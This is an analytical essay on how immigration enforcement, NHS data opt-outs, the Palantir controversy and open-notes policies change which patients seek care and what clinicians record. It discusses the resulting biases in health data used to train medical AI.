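The best evidence so far on what patients did comes from a study by Sarah Axeen and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Millman (2026), in *As Immigration Enforcement Increased in L.A., Foreign-Born Patients Made Fewer ER Visits*, summarises it for the University of Southern California, where most of the researchers work. Axeen's team used records from three public hospitals that treat many immigrants (Los Angeles General, Harbor-UCLA and Olive View-UCLA) to compare emergency visits by foreign-born and US-born patients in the 12 months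 before June 2025 and the four months after, when immigration officers carried out large operations in the city.

In the first four weeks, visits by foreign-born patients fell by more than 20% relative to visits by US-born patients. By October the gap had narrowed to 10%. Comparing foreign-born and US-born patients at the same hospitals rules out many other causes, such as a mild flu season or a change in opening hours, because these would have affected both groups.

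The foreign-born patients who did come were more likely to need hospital admission. Relative to US-born patients, their admission rate rose by 4.8 percentage points among people born in Mexico, 5.1 points among those born in Central or South America and 2.5 points among those born in Asia.

People may have put off care until they were seriously ill, but admission rates would also rise if people with minor problems stayed home and nobody got sicker. Suppose 1,000 foreign-born patients used to come to a hospital each month and 250 of them needed a bed. If 150 people with sprains and sore throats stop coming, the hospital still admits 250 patients, but the admission rate rises from 25% to 29.4%. That 4.4-point increase would account for nearly the whole rise among Mexican-born patients, although the real figure depends on how many patients these hospitals usually admit.

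The number of admissions would help distinguish these explanations. If it held steady while visits fell, the missing patients were mostly mild cases. If it rose, delay had probably made people sicker, and if it fell, some seriously ill people were staying away too. Doctors might also have admitted borderline patients more readily because they doubted these patients would return for a check-up. Any of these would change the mix of cases in the hospitals' records, which matters for a model trained on them.

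Patients reported their own country of birth, which could have exaggerated the fall. A frightened patient might come to hospital as usual but say that she was born in Texas. If each group made 1,000 visits and 50 foreign-born patients said they were born in the US, the records would show 950 foreign-born visits and 1,050 US-born ones. Foreign-born visits would appear to have fallen by almost 10% relative to US-born visits, even though everyone still came. The hospitals presumably had a birthplace on file for many returning patients, so misreporting on that scale seems unlikely. Still, the possibility makes the 10% gap in October less certain than the 20% drop in June.

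The study may understate the effect on undocumented patients because "foreign-born" includes naturalised citizens and green-card holders, most of whom have less to fear. If they kept coming as before, the drop among undocumented patients must have been steeper than the average for all foreign-born patients. But some foreign-born patients may have left Los Angeles or been in detention, and their absence would look like avoidance.

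### Missed appointments in Chicago

Routine care might suffer more than emergency care because it is easier to postpone. Researchers in Chicago compared children's appointments over seven years, including a period of heightened immigration enforcement. Kellner (2026), in *Pediatric no-shows increased during ICE surge in Chicago*, reports that Latino and Spanish-speaking families became significantly more likely to cancel or miss appointments during that period. Because the data cover seven years, the researchers are less likely to have mistaken an ordinary seasonal dip in attendance for an effect of the enforcement.

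The study is a conference presentation, and a missed appointment doesn't always mean that a patient goes without care. A family that cancels in October and comes in January still leaves a record, though a later one. For vaccinations, that delay may matter much more to the child than to a dataset.

### Enrolment in Medi-Cal

*Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, from UCLA's Latino policy institute (LPPI), measures enrolment in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, instead of visits. It tracks adults who joined through the state's expansion to people without legal status, with other adults on Medi-Cal as the comparison group. Enrolment in the expansion group rose from 1.42 million in January 2025 to nearly 1.45 million by mid-year, then fell to 1.38 million by December. It fell 4.8% in the second half of the year, compared with 2.3% among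 the other adults.

UCLA LPPI divided the loss of about 70,000 enrollees into three parts. If the expansion group had shrunk at the same rate as the others, it would have lost about 33,400 people (48%). ICE arrests could account for at most another 13,700 (20%), on the generous assumption that everyone arrested who might have qualified for Medi-Cal was enrolled. Neither factor explains the remaining 22,900 (33%), which the institute considers consistent with a "chilling effect", where eligible people avoid a programme out of fear.

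The institute calls its analysis descriptive. The 22,900 are a remainder, so they include the effect of anything else that affected the expansion group more. Higher wages may have pushed some people over the income limit. In May 2025 the governor also proposed freezing enrolment for undocumented adults from 2026, which may have discouraged some of them from applying or renewing. Even if fear explains the entire remainder, that is only about 1.6% of the people enrolled in June. This is much smaller than the drop in emergency visits, although losing coverage may affect a person's care for longer than skipping one visit.

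The comparison group is also a weak guide to what would have happened without the increase in arrests. In the first half of 2025, before arrests increased, expansion enrolment grew by 1.9% while enrolment among the other adults fell by 1.3%. If that growth would have continued, the true loss was larger than the 36,600 that the general decline doesn't explain. But California had opened full coverage to undocumented people aged 26 to 49 only at the start of 2024, and new programmes usually grow quickly and then level off, so some of the slowdown might have happened anyway.

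### Was it the data or the arrests?

A woman may skip her appointment because she is afraid that officers will stop her on the way there, or because she is afraid that the clinic's records will lead them to her home. The distinction matters for medical AI because better data protection could relieve only the second fear.

None of the 2025 studies can use timing to separate fear of data sharing from fear of immigration enforcement, because CMS sent the first data in June, the same month the large operations in Los Angeles began. State officials and health-care providers told the court under oath that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and using less emergency and preventive care. These witnesses were well placed to notice such changes, but they were supporting one side of a lawsuit and could not isolate the cause either.

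The kinds of care people avoided and requested fit fear of arrest better than fear of data sharing. A family that misses a child's appointment in Chicago avoids the journey but gains little privacy, since the clinic already has its address. UCLA LPPI also cites reports from health-care organisations that saw up to half of appointments cancelled and a substantial increase in requests for care at home. Someone who asks a nurse to visit her house is not trying to hide her address from the clinic.

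Medi-Cal enrolment should be better evidence about fear of data sharing, because people can apply without passing immigration officers but must give the government an address. Enrolment kept falling through the autumn, after Judge Chhabria had blocked the sharing of California's data. If fear of data sharing was the cause, people either had not heard about the ruling or did not trust it. Distrust would have been reasonable, because the ruling was temporary and ICE had already received the June files.

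Among members of the expansion group aged 26 to 49, enrolment also fell by similar amounts for Latinos (5.5%) and non-Latinos (6.0%). If fear of street arrests were the main cause, one might expect a larger fall among Latinos, the most visible targets of the operations. Similar falls are consistent with a cause that affected everyone in the programme, such as data sharing, but they are equally consistent with the governor's proposed freeze.

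Leaving Medi-Cal doesn't remove a person's address from the records that CMS already holds, so enrollees gain little privacy by leaving. People who have never applied have the most to gain by staying out. If people understand this, fear of data sharing should show up mainly as fewer new applications. To test this, researchers would need to count new applications and departures separately, because the enrolment totals combine them.

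Some immigrants also avoid benefits because of the "public charge" rule, under which the government can refuse permanent residence to people it expects to depend on public support. They fear that using Medicaid will count against them, not that an officer will find them through the data.

A 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times* found that 51% of immigrant adults were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. A separate question covered immigration-related concerns of any kind, not just data sharing. It found that 14% had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of such concerns, or had a family member who had. Among those who were probably undocumented, the share was 48%. Even if everyone in the 14% was also worried about data sharing, nearly three-quarters of the people with that worry reported no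 avoided care, either their own or a relative's.

When immigration enforcement increased in the past, people stayed away from health coverage even though nobody was known to be sharing Medicaid data. *Inside the Refrigerator* (Watson, 2014) found that children of noncitizens, including those who were citizens themselves, were less likely to be on Medicaid when federal immigration enforcement increased. *Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018) studied Secure Communities, a programme that checked the fingerprints of people booked into local jails against immigration databases. After it began in a county, Hispanic citizens there became less likely to use food stamps and to sign up for subsidised health insurance. The data this programme shared came from jails, and Hispanic citizens seem to have feared drawing attention to relatives who could be deported, not a leak from a clinic.

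Comparing the states that sued with those that didn't could provide a better test. If fear of data sharing keeps people away, enrolment should have held up better in the 22 states where the court limited sharing, after adjusting for the number of ICE arrests in each place. But some of the states that sued also had especially intense enforcement, including in Los Angeles, Chicago and Minnesota. A fair comparison would need counties with similar arrest rates in both groups of states, and residents who knew which rules applied to them.

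### When nobody risks arrest on the way

Other groups fear what their medical records could lead to but are not at risk of arrest in the waiting room, so their behaviour better isolates the effect of fear about data.

Pilots are the clearest case of people avoiding care because of what a record might do to them. An American pilot needs a medical certificate to fly, and must list recent visits to health professionals when applying for one. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*. About 56% said they had at some point avoided health care because they were afraid of losing their certificate, and about 27% had misrepresented or withheld information on a health questionnaire. The pilots chose whether to take the survey, and those with a grievance against the system may have been more likely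 to reply. "At some point" also covers a whole career, so the 56% figure has the same drawbacks as answers to the "have you ever" questions about withholding.

Teenagers also say they would avoid care if their parents were told about it. *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (Reddy, Fleming and Swain, 2002) reports a survey of 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell parents that their daughters were seeking prescription contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or would delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. The girls were predicting how they would respond to a rule that did not exist, and people are not very good at predicting what they will do. The Californian trial of confidentiality promises has the same weakness.

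The evidence on drug use in pregnancy is more mixed. For *Women's Perspectives on Screening for Alcohol and Drug Use in Prenatal Care*, Roberts and Nuru-Jeter (2010) interviewed low-income women who used alcohol or drugs. Some described avoiding prenatal visits because they expected a positive test to be reported to the authorities and feared losing their children. Interviews like these show that such avoidance happens, but they cannot show how common it is.

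*Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use in Pregnancy With Rates of Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome* (Faherty et al., 2019) compared how often babies were born with drug withdrawal under different state laws. Withdrawal was more common where states treated drug use in pregnancy as a crime, as child abuse or as grounds for detaining the woman. The study found no association where states only required professionals to report suspected drug use. That suggests the threat of punishment matters more than the report. However, withdrawal in newborns is an indirect measure of whether women avoid care, since a woman might miss half her prenatal visits without affecting whether her baby has symptoms.

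The best-known null result concerns HIV testing. In the 1990s many US states began requiring clinics to give the health department the names of people who tested positive, and critics warned that people would stop getting tested. Nakashima and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of HIV Reporting by Name on Use of HIV Testing in Publicly Funded Counseling and Testing Programs*, compared the number of tests before and after the change in six states. Testing rose in four states and fell in Louisiana and Michigan, but the declines were no larger than expected from earlier trends.

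This is stronger evidence than the pilots' survey in one respect, because the researchers counted real tests instead of asking people what they had done or would do. But a steady total can hide changes in particular groups. Testing among people who inject drugs, for instance, fell in some of the six states. People who feared being named could often still take an anonymous test, which created no record in their name.

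Whether people stayed away from care may also depend on how much they knew and what they stood to lose. A pilot knows which form asks about doctor's visits and that her answer could end her career. Someone going for an HIV test in 1995 may never have heard of the reporting rule, and the names went to a health department, which had little reason to punish anyone. Medicaid patients in 2025 fall between these cases, because few can have known the details of the rules but some risked deportation.

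## Who removes their records from research databases, and what sets them off?

Patients who opt out withhold their records from researchers, but their care doesn't change. The best evidence on who opts out comes from England, because its National Health Service (NHS) counts opt-outs and one government plan led more than a million people to opt out within a month.

### What the English opt-out stops

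Patients use the national data opt-out to tell the NHS not to use their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out stays in force, even after death, unless the patient withdraws it. Where the opt-out applies, the NHS removes the patient's entire record before releasing data. Researchers learn only how many patients and records are missing, according to NHS Digital, the agency that used to run these releases.

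The national data opt-out has broad exceptions. According to NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out*, it does not cover a patient's own care, properly anonymised data, the control of infectious disease or disclosures that the law requires. Patients who have opted out can still agree to join a particular study, and researchers keep any data they received before a patient opted out. According to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out* page, the national register of cancers and rare diseases is also exempt and has a separate opt-out.

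Patients can also register a "type 1" opt-out with their general practitioner (GP), which stops their GP record from leaving the practice for anything except care. Either opt-out stops new data from reaching the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a large research database of GP records, according to *Medical Records*, a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Ahmed, 2026).

Other datasets apply only one of the two opt-outs. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026), a briefing from a privacy campaign group, describes a collection of GP records that the NHS made for pandemic research, which applied type 1 opt-outs but not national ones. The group objects that Health Data Research UK, a research institute, later used this collection to train an AI model. If that account is right, the training data included records of people who had registered only the national opt-out.

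### From care.data to the summer of 2021

The opt-out began with care.data, NHS England's plan for a national database of patient records. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, attribute the plan's failure to a lack of public trust in decisions about sharing data. People who objected to the plan in 2014 could register a type 1 opt-out, a type 2 opt-out or both. Type 2 stopped the central NHS data agency from sharing information for purposes other than care (NHS Digital, *Care Information Choices*). About 1.2 million people had a type 2 opt-out by 2016. In May 2018, after a review by the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on health data, the NHS replaced type 2 with the national data opt-out and carried over existing refusals.

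Some patients may not have chosen those early refusals themselves. Tazare and colleagues cite an analysis of 2017 data suggesting that a few practices had opted out their patients by default. medConfidential replies that in 2018 the NHS wrote to everyone aged 13 or over with a type 2 opt-out, and that the total kept rising afterwards, which would be surprising if many people had learned from the letters of an opt-out they never chose. But many people ignore official letters, so this is weak evidence either way.

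On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR), a plan to collect coded GP records from across England in a central pseudonymised database. Campaigners urged people to opt out before the 23 June deadline. Tazare and colleagues used the NHS's published counts to see who did. Between the end of May and the end of June, 1,339,862 more people registered national opt-outs, raising the share of GP-registered patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%.

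| Group | Opted out, end of May 2021 | Opted out, end of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.77% | 4.97% |
| Women and girls | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Men and boys | 2.51% | 4.41% |
| Aged 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Aged 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 70–79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |

Before the plan, people in their seventies had the highest opt-out rate of any age group, but a month later people in their thirties did. Adults aged 30 to 59 make up 41% of registered patients but accounted for 59% of the new opt-outs. A researcher who had corrected for missing patients in May would therefore have needed a different correction in July.

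The opt-out rate also varied by place, from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham by the end of June. In Leicester it had more than tripled within the month. Tazare and colleagues compared GP practices by the deprivation of the surrounding area and found no clear link. But *Questions of trust*, a blog post from the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, reports that in July 2023 the rate was about a third higher in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. The national rate barely changed between those dates, so the findings probably differ because of their methods. Rates vary so much between practices that a difference of a third could easily be missed in a plot of individual practices, and a practice's postcode is only a rough guide to how poor its patients are.

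The timing leaves little doubt that GPDPR and the campaign against it set off the surge in opt-outs. Kelly reports about 107,000 opt-outs in May and nearly 1.3 million in June in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. After NHS Digital postponed the scheme, the opt-out rate levelled off, at 5.39% in November 2021 and 5.40% in January 2024. The controversy faded, but there was no sign that many people opted back in.

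Many people who opted out may have picked the wrong form. The type 1 opt-out kept GP records inside the practice, but its rate rose only from 2.59% to 3.3% while the national opt-out rate more than doubled, according to medConfidential. The group blames the NHS for signposting only the national opt-out. That opt-out does not apply when NHS Digital uses its legal powers to require data, so these people's records would probably still have entered the central database, and the opt-out would have blocked only later releases to researchers.

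None of these counts include people's reasons for opting out. Some may have opted out because they feared surveillance. Others may have disliked companies profiting from NHS data, or resented being given six weeks to object. Researchers lose their records whatever the reason, but better security would reassure only those who feared surveillance.

### Can opt-outs create a link that isn't there?

Tazare and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million in which 10% of people had anxiety and 1% had a rare cancer, with the two conditions assigned independently at random. They measured the link with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of having the cancer among people with anxiety by the odds among everyone else. A ratio of 1 means no link, and the simulation gave 0.9996 with everyone in the data. They then removed people who opted out and calculated the ratio again.

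They contradict themselves on when opting out biases the estimate. They write that the estimate stays unbiased if opting out is associated with only one of the two conditions. A few sentences later, they write that a false association may appear if opting out is associated with "either the exposure or the outcome", meaning either anxiety or the cancer. A little algebra shows which statement is correct.

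The simulated population has four groups: 10,000 people with both conditions, 990,000 with anxiety only, 90,000 with cancer only and 8,910,000 with neither. If *s* is the share of a group that stays in the data, then each group shrinks to its original size times its own *s*, and

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*s* for both × *s* for neither) ÷ (*s* for anxiety only × *s* for cancer only).

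The answer from the data is correct whenever the fraction on the right equals 1. The four patterns of opting out below use rates invented for illustration.

| What drives opting out | Neither | Anxiety only | Cancer only | Both | Observed odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety alone | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Anxiety and cancer, each adding 15 points | 5% | 20% | 20% | 35% | 0.96 |
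| Anxiety and cancer, each cutting the share who stay by the same proportion | 5% | 20% | 20% | 32.6% | 1.00 |
| Only the combination | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0.84 |

If only anxiety affects opting out, its effect appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the odds ratio and cancels, so the first statement is right and the second is wrong. Even if both conditions affect opting out, the odds ratio may not be biased. In the third pattern, almost a third of the people with both conditions leave, and the odds ratio is still exactly 1. A false association appears only if people with both conditions stay more or less often than the two separate effects, multiplied together, would predict. That seems likely in practice, since nothing makes the effects multiply exactly.

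Even when the odds ratio is unbiased, other estimates from the same data can be wrong. In the first pattern, anxiety affects 10% of the population but only 8.6% of the people left in the dataset. A researcher using this dataset would estimate the link between anxiety and cancer correctly but underestimate how common anxiety is.

Researchers cannot detect any of this from the records they have. They would see the same numbers, including the 0.84 in the last row, if anxious people really did get this cancer less often and 5% of every group had opted out at random. To tell the two situations apart, they would need to know how many people with each combination of conditions left, but the NHS deleted that information from the dataset along with those people's records. Its rules also forbid researchers from trying to work out who is missing.

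Published totals help a little, because researchers could give more weight to the remaining women in their thirties to make up for those who left. This works only if the women who stayed resemble those who left in every other way that matters, and researchers can't tell whether they do from the published counts, which cover age, sex and area one at a time. Tazare and colleagues conclude that researchers can neither measure the bias nor properly correct it with the data available to them. But the NHS still holds the records for care, and its opt-out policy does not cover aggregate counts, so it could apparently publish opt-out rates by diagnosis, though some of the people counted might object to that as well.

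Even for mental illness, the direction of the bias is unclear. Tazare and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had experienced poor mental health were more willing than others to share their data. If they acted on that willingness, research databases would over-represent them. By contrast, distressed women reported withholding more from their clinicians.

### Palantir and the 2026 opt-outs

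In 2023 NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million to run the Federated Data Platform, which links hospital information such as waiting lists, theatre schedules and discharge plans. ICE later passed Medicaid data to Palantir.

The national opt-out does not keep a patient's data off the platform. The NHS tells patients this on its page *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records*, explaining that the platform uses their data for direct care. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) said in a written answer in June that the opt-out does not "currently" apply to the platform's products, in most cases because they support direct care, and that NHS bodies must apply it if they start using the data for a purpose it covers.

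When a patient registers the opt-out in protest at Palantir, their data stays on Palantir's platform but is left out of many university studies. medConfidential's *Wes Streeting's final Bill*, a commentary on the government's Health Bill, predicts that opt-outs will continue to mainly affect academic research, the use that worries the public least.

Official explanations have been confusing. In November 2023, NHS England changed its website's answer on whether patients could opt out of the platform. The old answer began with "No", while the new one said the national opt-out "will always be respected", according to a parliamentary question that Markham (2023) answered in *NHS England*. In June 2026, the National Data Guardian said the opt-out did not apply to the platform "at this time". She deleted the passage in July because it was not relevant to the main point of her statement and might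 have confused people.

That statement was about a more serious problem. NHS England had told the National Data Guardian in its data-protection assessment that only NHS staff could see identifiable patient information on the platform, but she learned from press reports that some outside contractors could see it too (National Data Guardian, 2026). NHS England apologised for the error and said the contractors needed this access for specific technical work, a claim she could not verify. Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, reports that Palantir employees were among those with access.

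Opt-outs have risen again, though by much less than in 2021. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, published in September 2026, the health minister James Frith wrote that he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir and its effect on people's willingness to share data. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he counted about 60,000 more opt-outs over four months, after a rise of about 20,000 when the NHS announced the platform in 2023. He attributed the recent rise to media interest. The 60,000 are about 0.1% of England's population and fewer than one-twentieth of the number who opted out in June 2021. Frith also said the national rate before GPDPR was below 1%, but the NHS's own counts put it at 2.77%. His lower figure makes the 2021 wave look more dramatic than it was.

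The latest national opt-out rate, for 31 May 2026, was 5.62%, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, which also reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults. A third of them remembered news stories about Palantir, and 41% of that third said the stories had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. That is about 14% of all respondents, far more than the 0.1% who acted. Some of the 14% may have opted out already, but most of the gap is probably the usual difference between what people say in surveys and what they do.

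In the same survey, 27% believed that they had opted out. Even allowing for type 1 opt-outs, most of them must be mistaken. So the survey's finding that people who have opted out are more confident than average in the NHS's data protection (64% against 52%) mainly describes people who only think they have opted out. The women surveyed also reported fewer opt-outs than the men, whereas official counts show more among women, which is another sign that the survey isn't measuring the people whose records are missing.

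Patients who want their data off the platform can instead use Article 21 of the UK's data-protection law, which lets them object to a particular use of their data. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. By the end of September, more than 44,000 people had filed such objections through the campaign group 38 Degrees, according to *44,000 object to Palantir's NHS data platform, the Guardian reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). NHS England promised to respond to them under data-protection law, and said that NHS organisations control the data and that suppliers cannot use it for their own purposes. These objections target the platform, so researchers needn't lose any data.

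The campaigners object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and for American immigration enforcement. This is mostly a moral and political complaint about the company. An English patient can opt out in protest without expecting Palantir to use her blood tests against her, so not all of the 60,000 opt-outs can count as evidence of surveillance fear.

The dispute will probably last for years. On 16 November 2026 Frith told Parliament that the government would extend the contract by two years, to 2029, calling this "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a successor will begin in late 2027 and that Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. GP records could trigger opt-outs again, as they did in 2021. Ministers promised in 2023 to keep them out of the national platform, but *WhatsApps show Palantir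 lobbying to include GP data* (Campbell, 2026) describes a briefing note in which Palantir urged a minister to include them. Campbell writes for Foxglove, which campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS.

### Australia and 23andMe

A larger share of people opted out in Australia than in England when the government planned a shared online health record for everyone who didn't refuse one. About 2.5 million people, roughly a tenth of those eligible, had refused by the deadline in January 2019. One complaint was that police might obtain records without a court order, and parliament changed the law before the deadline to require one. Patients who refused gave up more than those in England do, because their own doctors could not use the shared record either.

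The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, so a buyer might acquire its customers' DNA data. Its interim chief executive told Congress that by June about 1.9 million customers, around 15% of the total, had asked the company to delete their data. The bankruptcy gave customers a specific event to react to, and genetic data cannot be changed once someone else has it. Customers also lost little by leaving, since most had already read their results.

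### Does it matter if 5% are missing?

medConfidential argues that it doesn't. Researchers keep predicting that opt-outs will ruin their data, the group points out, and have never published evidence of it. For national averages, arithmetic is largely on its side. Suppose a condition affects 10% of the population and people who opt out are twice as likely as others to have it. With 5.62% of patients missing, the remaining records would still show a rate of 9.5%. The loss of numbers is also modest. Tazare and colleagues describe a study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. If 5% of patients opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, to 71%.

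Some of the group's evidence is weaker than it looks. The group cites the national cancer registry, whose keepers predicted a disaster that did not happen, but the registry is exempt from the national opt-out. The lack of published evidence of bias is also unsurprising, because researchers cannot see the records they would need to find it. Studies found CPRD broadly representative of the UK by age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, but only up to May 2021, just before the national opt-out rate nearly doubled.

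Adding records reduces random error but not the bias from opt-outs. In the last row of the invented example, only 5.02% of the population opts out, yet anxious people appear to have 16% lower odds of the cancer. With 10 million people, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.82 to 0.86, so the false result would look almost certain.

A low national opt-out rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If half the members of a group that makes up 2% of the population opted out, they would add only one percentage point to the national rate. It is unknown whether England has such a group. The 2017 data showed higher opt-out rates among Black people than among white or Asian people, but Tazare and colleagues could find no ethnicity figures for the 2021 wave.

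No study covered here has tested whether opt-outs made a medical AI worse. At the present rate, opt-outs are probably a minor problem for models trained on the whole population, especially compared with omissions by American service members, who left half of their recent mental-health diagnoses off their forms. Opt-outs could matter much more for a model meant for a small group or a single town.

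## Do clinicians and institutions change what they record or share?

A patient can tell her doctor everything, never opt out, and still end up with a misleading record, because the doctor decides what to write and the clinic decides who gets a copy. Most research on how clinicians change their notes is about open notes, the practice of letting patients read their doctors' notes online, which many health systems have now adopted. This research shows how clinicians write when they know they have a new reader. But they usually change their notes to avoid upsetting the patient, so the research is only indirect evidence about fear of outside agencies.

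### When patients can read their notes

Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, reviewed 42 studies of what happened after patients gained online access to their records. Only eight analysed actual notes. The language in those notes became simpler and its emotional tone changed, while findings on length conflicted. The other studies relied on reports from clinicians and patients. Many clinicians said they had become less open, especially about sensitive matters and unconfirmed suspicions.

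*Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* brings together several surveys. In Sweden, 22% of mental-health clinicians (147 people) said they wrote less candid notes, as did 67% of oncologists in a much smaller survey (43 people). In the United States, 69% of mental-health clinicians (108 people) said they included less detail. A quarter of American primary care doctors had changed how they recorded differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms.

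The gap between 22% and 69% may come mostly from how the questions were worded. A psychiatrist who cuts jargon writes fewer details without concealing anything, whereas "less candid" implies withholding information. Neither figure shows how many notes changed or whether they left out anything important.

One English GP quoted in *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* had begun to write only facts and observations, leaving out thoughts that would normally help the next doctor. Many of the other GPs quoted described what they would need to do, which is weaker evidence than an account of what they had done.

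When doctors leave unconfirmed suspicions out of their notes, a model trained on those notes may lose useful information. Suppose a doctor suspects bipolar disorder in March but writes nothing about it until she confirms it in September. The record then shows six months of ordinary depression followed by a sudden change of diagnosis. Had she recorded her suspicion, the model could have learned which early signs prompted it. This is an inference about how such models learn, and the open-notes studies did not test it.

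The best direct evidence from mental-health care seems reassuring. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compared 453 notes written before patients could read their notes with 423 written afterwards. Ten clinicians at three German psychiatric clinics wrote the notes, which covered 97 patients. Two raters divided most of the notes between them and scored each one for 16 language features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (present). The average score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21 and for stigmatising language from 1.32 to 1.10, and the notes became easier to understand. In interviews, the clinicians said that the information they recorded had mostly stayed the same.

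But the earlier notes came from the clinics' internal system and the later ones from a separate patient portal. Clinicians still wrote their standard notes internally, then either pasted them into the portal or rewrote them for the patient. The study therefore compared old internal notes with new patient-facing copies, and a developer who trained a model on the internal system might see no change. The researchers also excluded patients who were suicidal or psychotic, about whom clinicians probably have the most to leave out. The raters scored the wording, so a kindly written note that omitted a symptom could have received a good score.

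Open notes also create a risk that relatives or abusers will pressure vulnerable patients into showing their records, as Meier-Diedrich and colleagues mention in their review. Some clinicians respond by keeping a second, private set of notes, sometimes called a shadow record. The clinician who wrote these notes still has the information, but other doctors may never see it, and models won't be trained on it.

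All of these studies looked at free text. Developers more often take their labels from diagnosis codes, which clinicians have less freedom to change because the insurer or health system may need them for payment. A finding that a fifth of clinicians write less candidly therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the codes are wrong.

### Leaving out immigration status

Some American clinics have deliberately stopped recording information that immigration officers could use. In *Assessment of Perspectives on Health Care System Efforts to Mitigate Perceived Risks*, an interview study from 2020, staff at some facilities described reviewing their intake forms and notes to make sure nobody asked for or recorded immigration status. This was a formal policy at some facilities, an informal one at others, and sometimes just the habit of a few clinicians. One clinician told patients, "I don't need to know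 your whole story." The practice therefore existed well before the 2025 data transfers, but the interviews cannot establish how common it was.

Clinicians may leave a patient's immigration status blank for reasons other than protecting the patient. *A service evaluation of clinicians' Signposting of asylum seekers and refugees* surveyed 50 doctors and nurses at one English emergency department, and 46 said they never or rarely asked about immigration status. Only 21 thought they definitely or probably shouldn't ask routinely, so at least 25 of the 46 must have had some other reason, such as lack of time or never having thought of it.

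Whether leaving information out of the record helps the patient depends largely on whether the next clinician needs it. A surgeon can remove an appendix without knowing the patient's visa status, and if nobody records that status, officers with a warrant cannot get it from the record. But an anaesthetist who doesn't know that a patient uses opioids may give her the wrong dose. Even immigration status has some medical use. Several people in the American interviews said that avoiding the subject conflicted with their efforts to learn about patients' housing, work and other social influences on health.

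Missing data on legal status affects researchers more than clinicians. Most nationally representative health surveys ask only about country of origin and citizenship, according to *Documenting legal status*, a review of how researchers measure undocumented status. Without data on legal status, a developer cannot check whether a model works worse for undocumented patients. Birthplace is a poor substitute because it groups them with naturalised citizens, a problem that also affected the study of emergency visits in Los Angeles.

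Asking about immigration status may also reduce the data a clinic collects, if it makes patients leave. *Proof of Citizenship at the Point of Care* analysed a California survey from 2019 to 2022 and found that immigrants who had been asked for a social security number or proof of citizenship were more likely to delay or forgo care. The people asked were disproportionately noncitizens and people with limited English, who face other obstacles to care, so the request may not have caused the whole difference. But if it caused some of it, a clinic that stops asking loses one field in its dataset and keeps patients who would otherwise be missing entirely. For most clinics that looks worthwhile, as long as nobody needs the answer to establish coverage.

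Leaving immigration status out of records gives limited protection, though. ICE wants addresses, which a clinic can hardly avoid collecting, and a hospital's billing can roughly reveal patients' immigration status even when its forms omit it.

### Should hospitals warn patients about Emergency Medicaid?

Emergency Medicaid pays hospitals for emergency and pregnancy care for immigrants whose status excludes them from ordinary Medicaid. Enrolment is therefore an obvious clue to immigration status for officers searching the Medicaid database. If hospitals warn patients about this, they may frighten them away from treatment, but patients who aren't warned may give their addresses without knowing the risk.

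Leonardo Cuello, a Medicaid researcher at Georgetown University, predicted to KFF Health News that many immigrants would stop getting emergency treatment if hospitals warned them. He said that half of Emergency Medicaid cases are births of US citizens. Sarah Grusin, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argued that hospitals should tell patients anyway, because nobody can protect the information once they have submitted it. Neither had measured what patients do after a warning.

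The choice of whether to warn patients may be less stark than it sounds, because federal law requires hospitals to treat and stabilise anyone who arrives with a life-threatening condition, whether or not she applies for Medicaid. Staff usually help patients apply while they are still in the hospital. A warning at that point comes too late to keep the patient from coming in, although she may tell relatives, who then stay at home. If she declines to apply, the hospital may go unpaid and she may get a bill, so hospitals have a financial reason to keep quiet as well as a medical one.

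Grusin's advice also suggests a more useful warning than "ICE may see this". She said that people who have enrolled before, or whose addresses are easy to find online, should assume that immigration officers already have their information. They risk less by applying again than someone whose address is in no government database. A warning that explained this might deter fewer people, but hospital clerks would need to keep up with court rulings that changed several times in a year.

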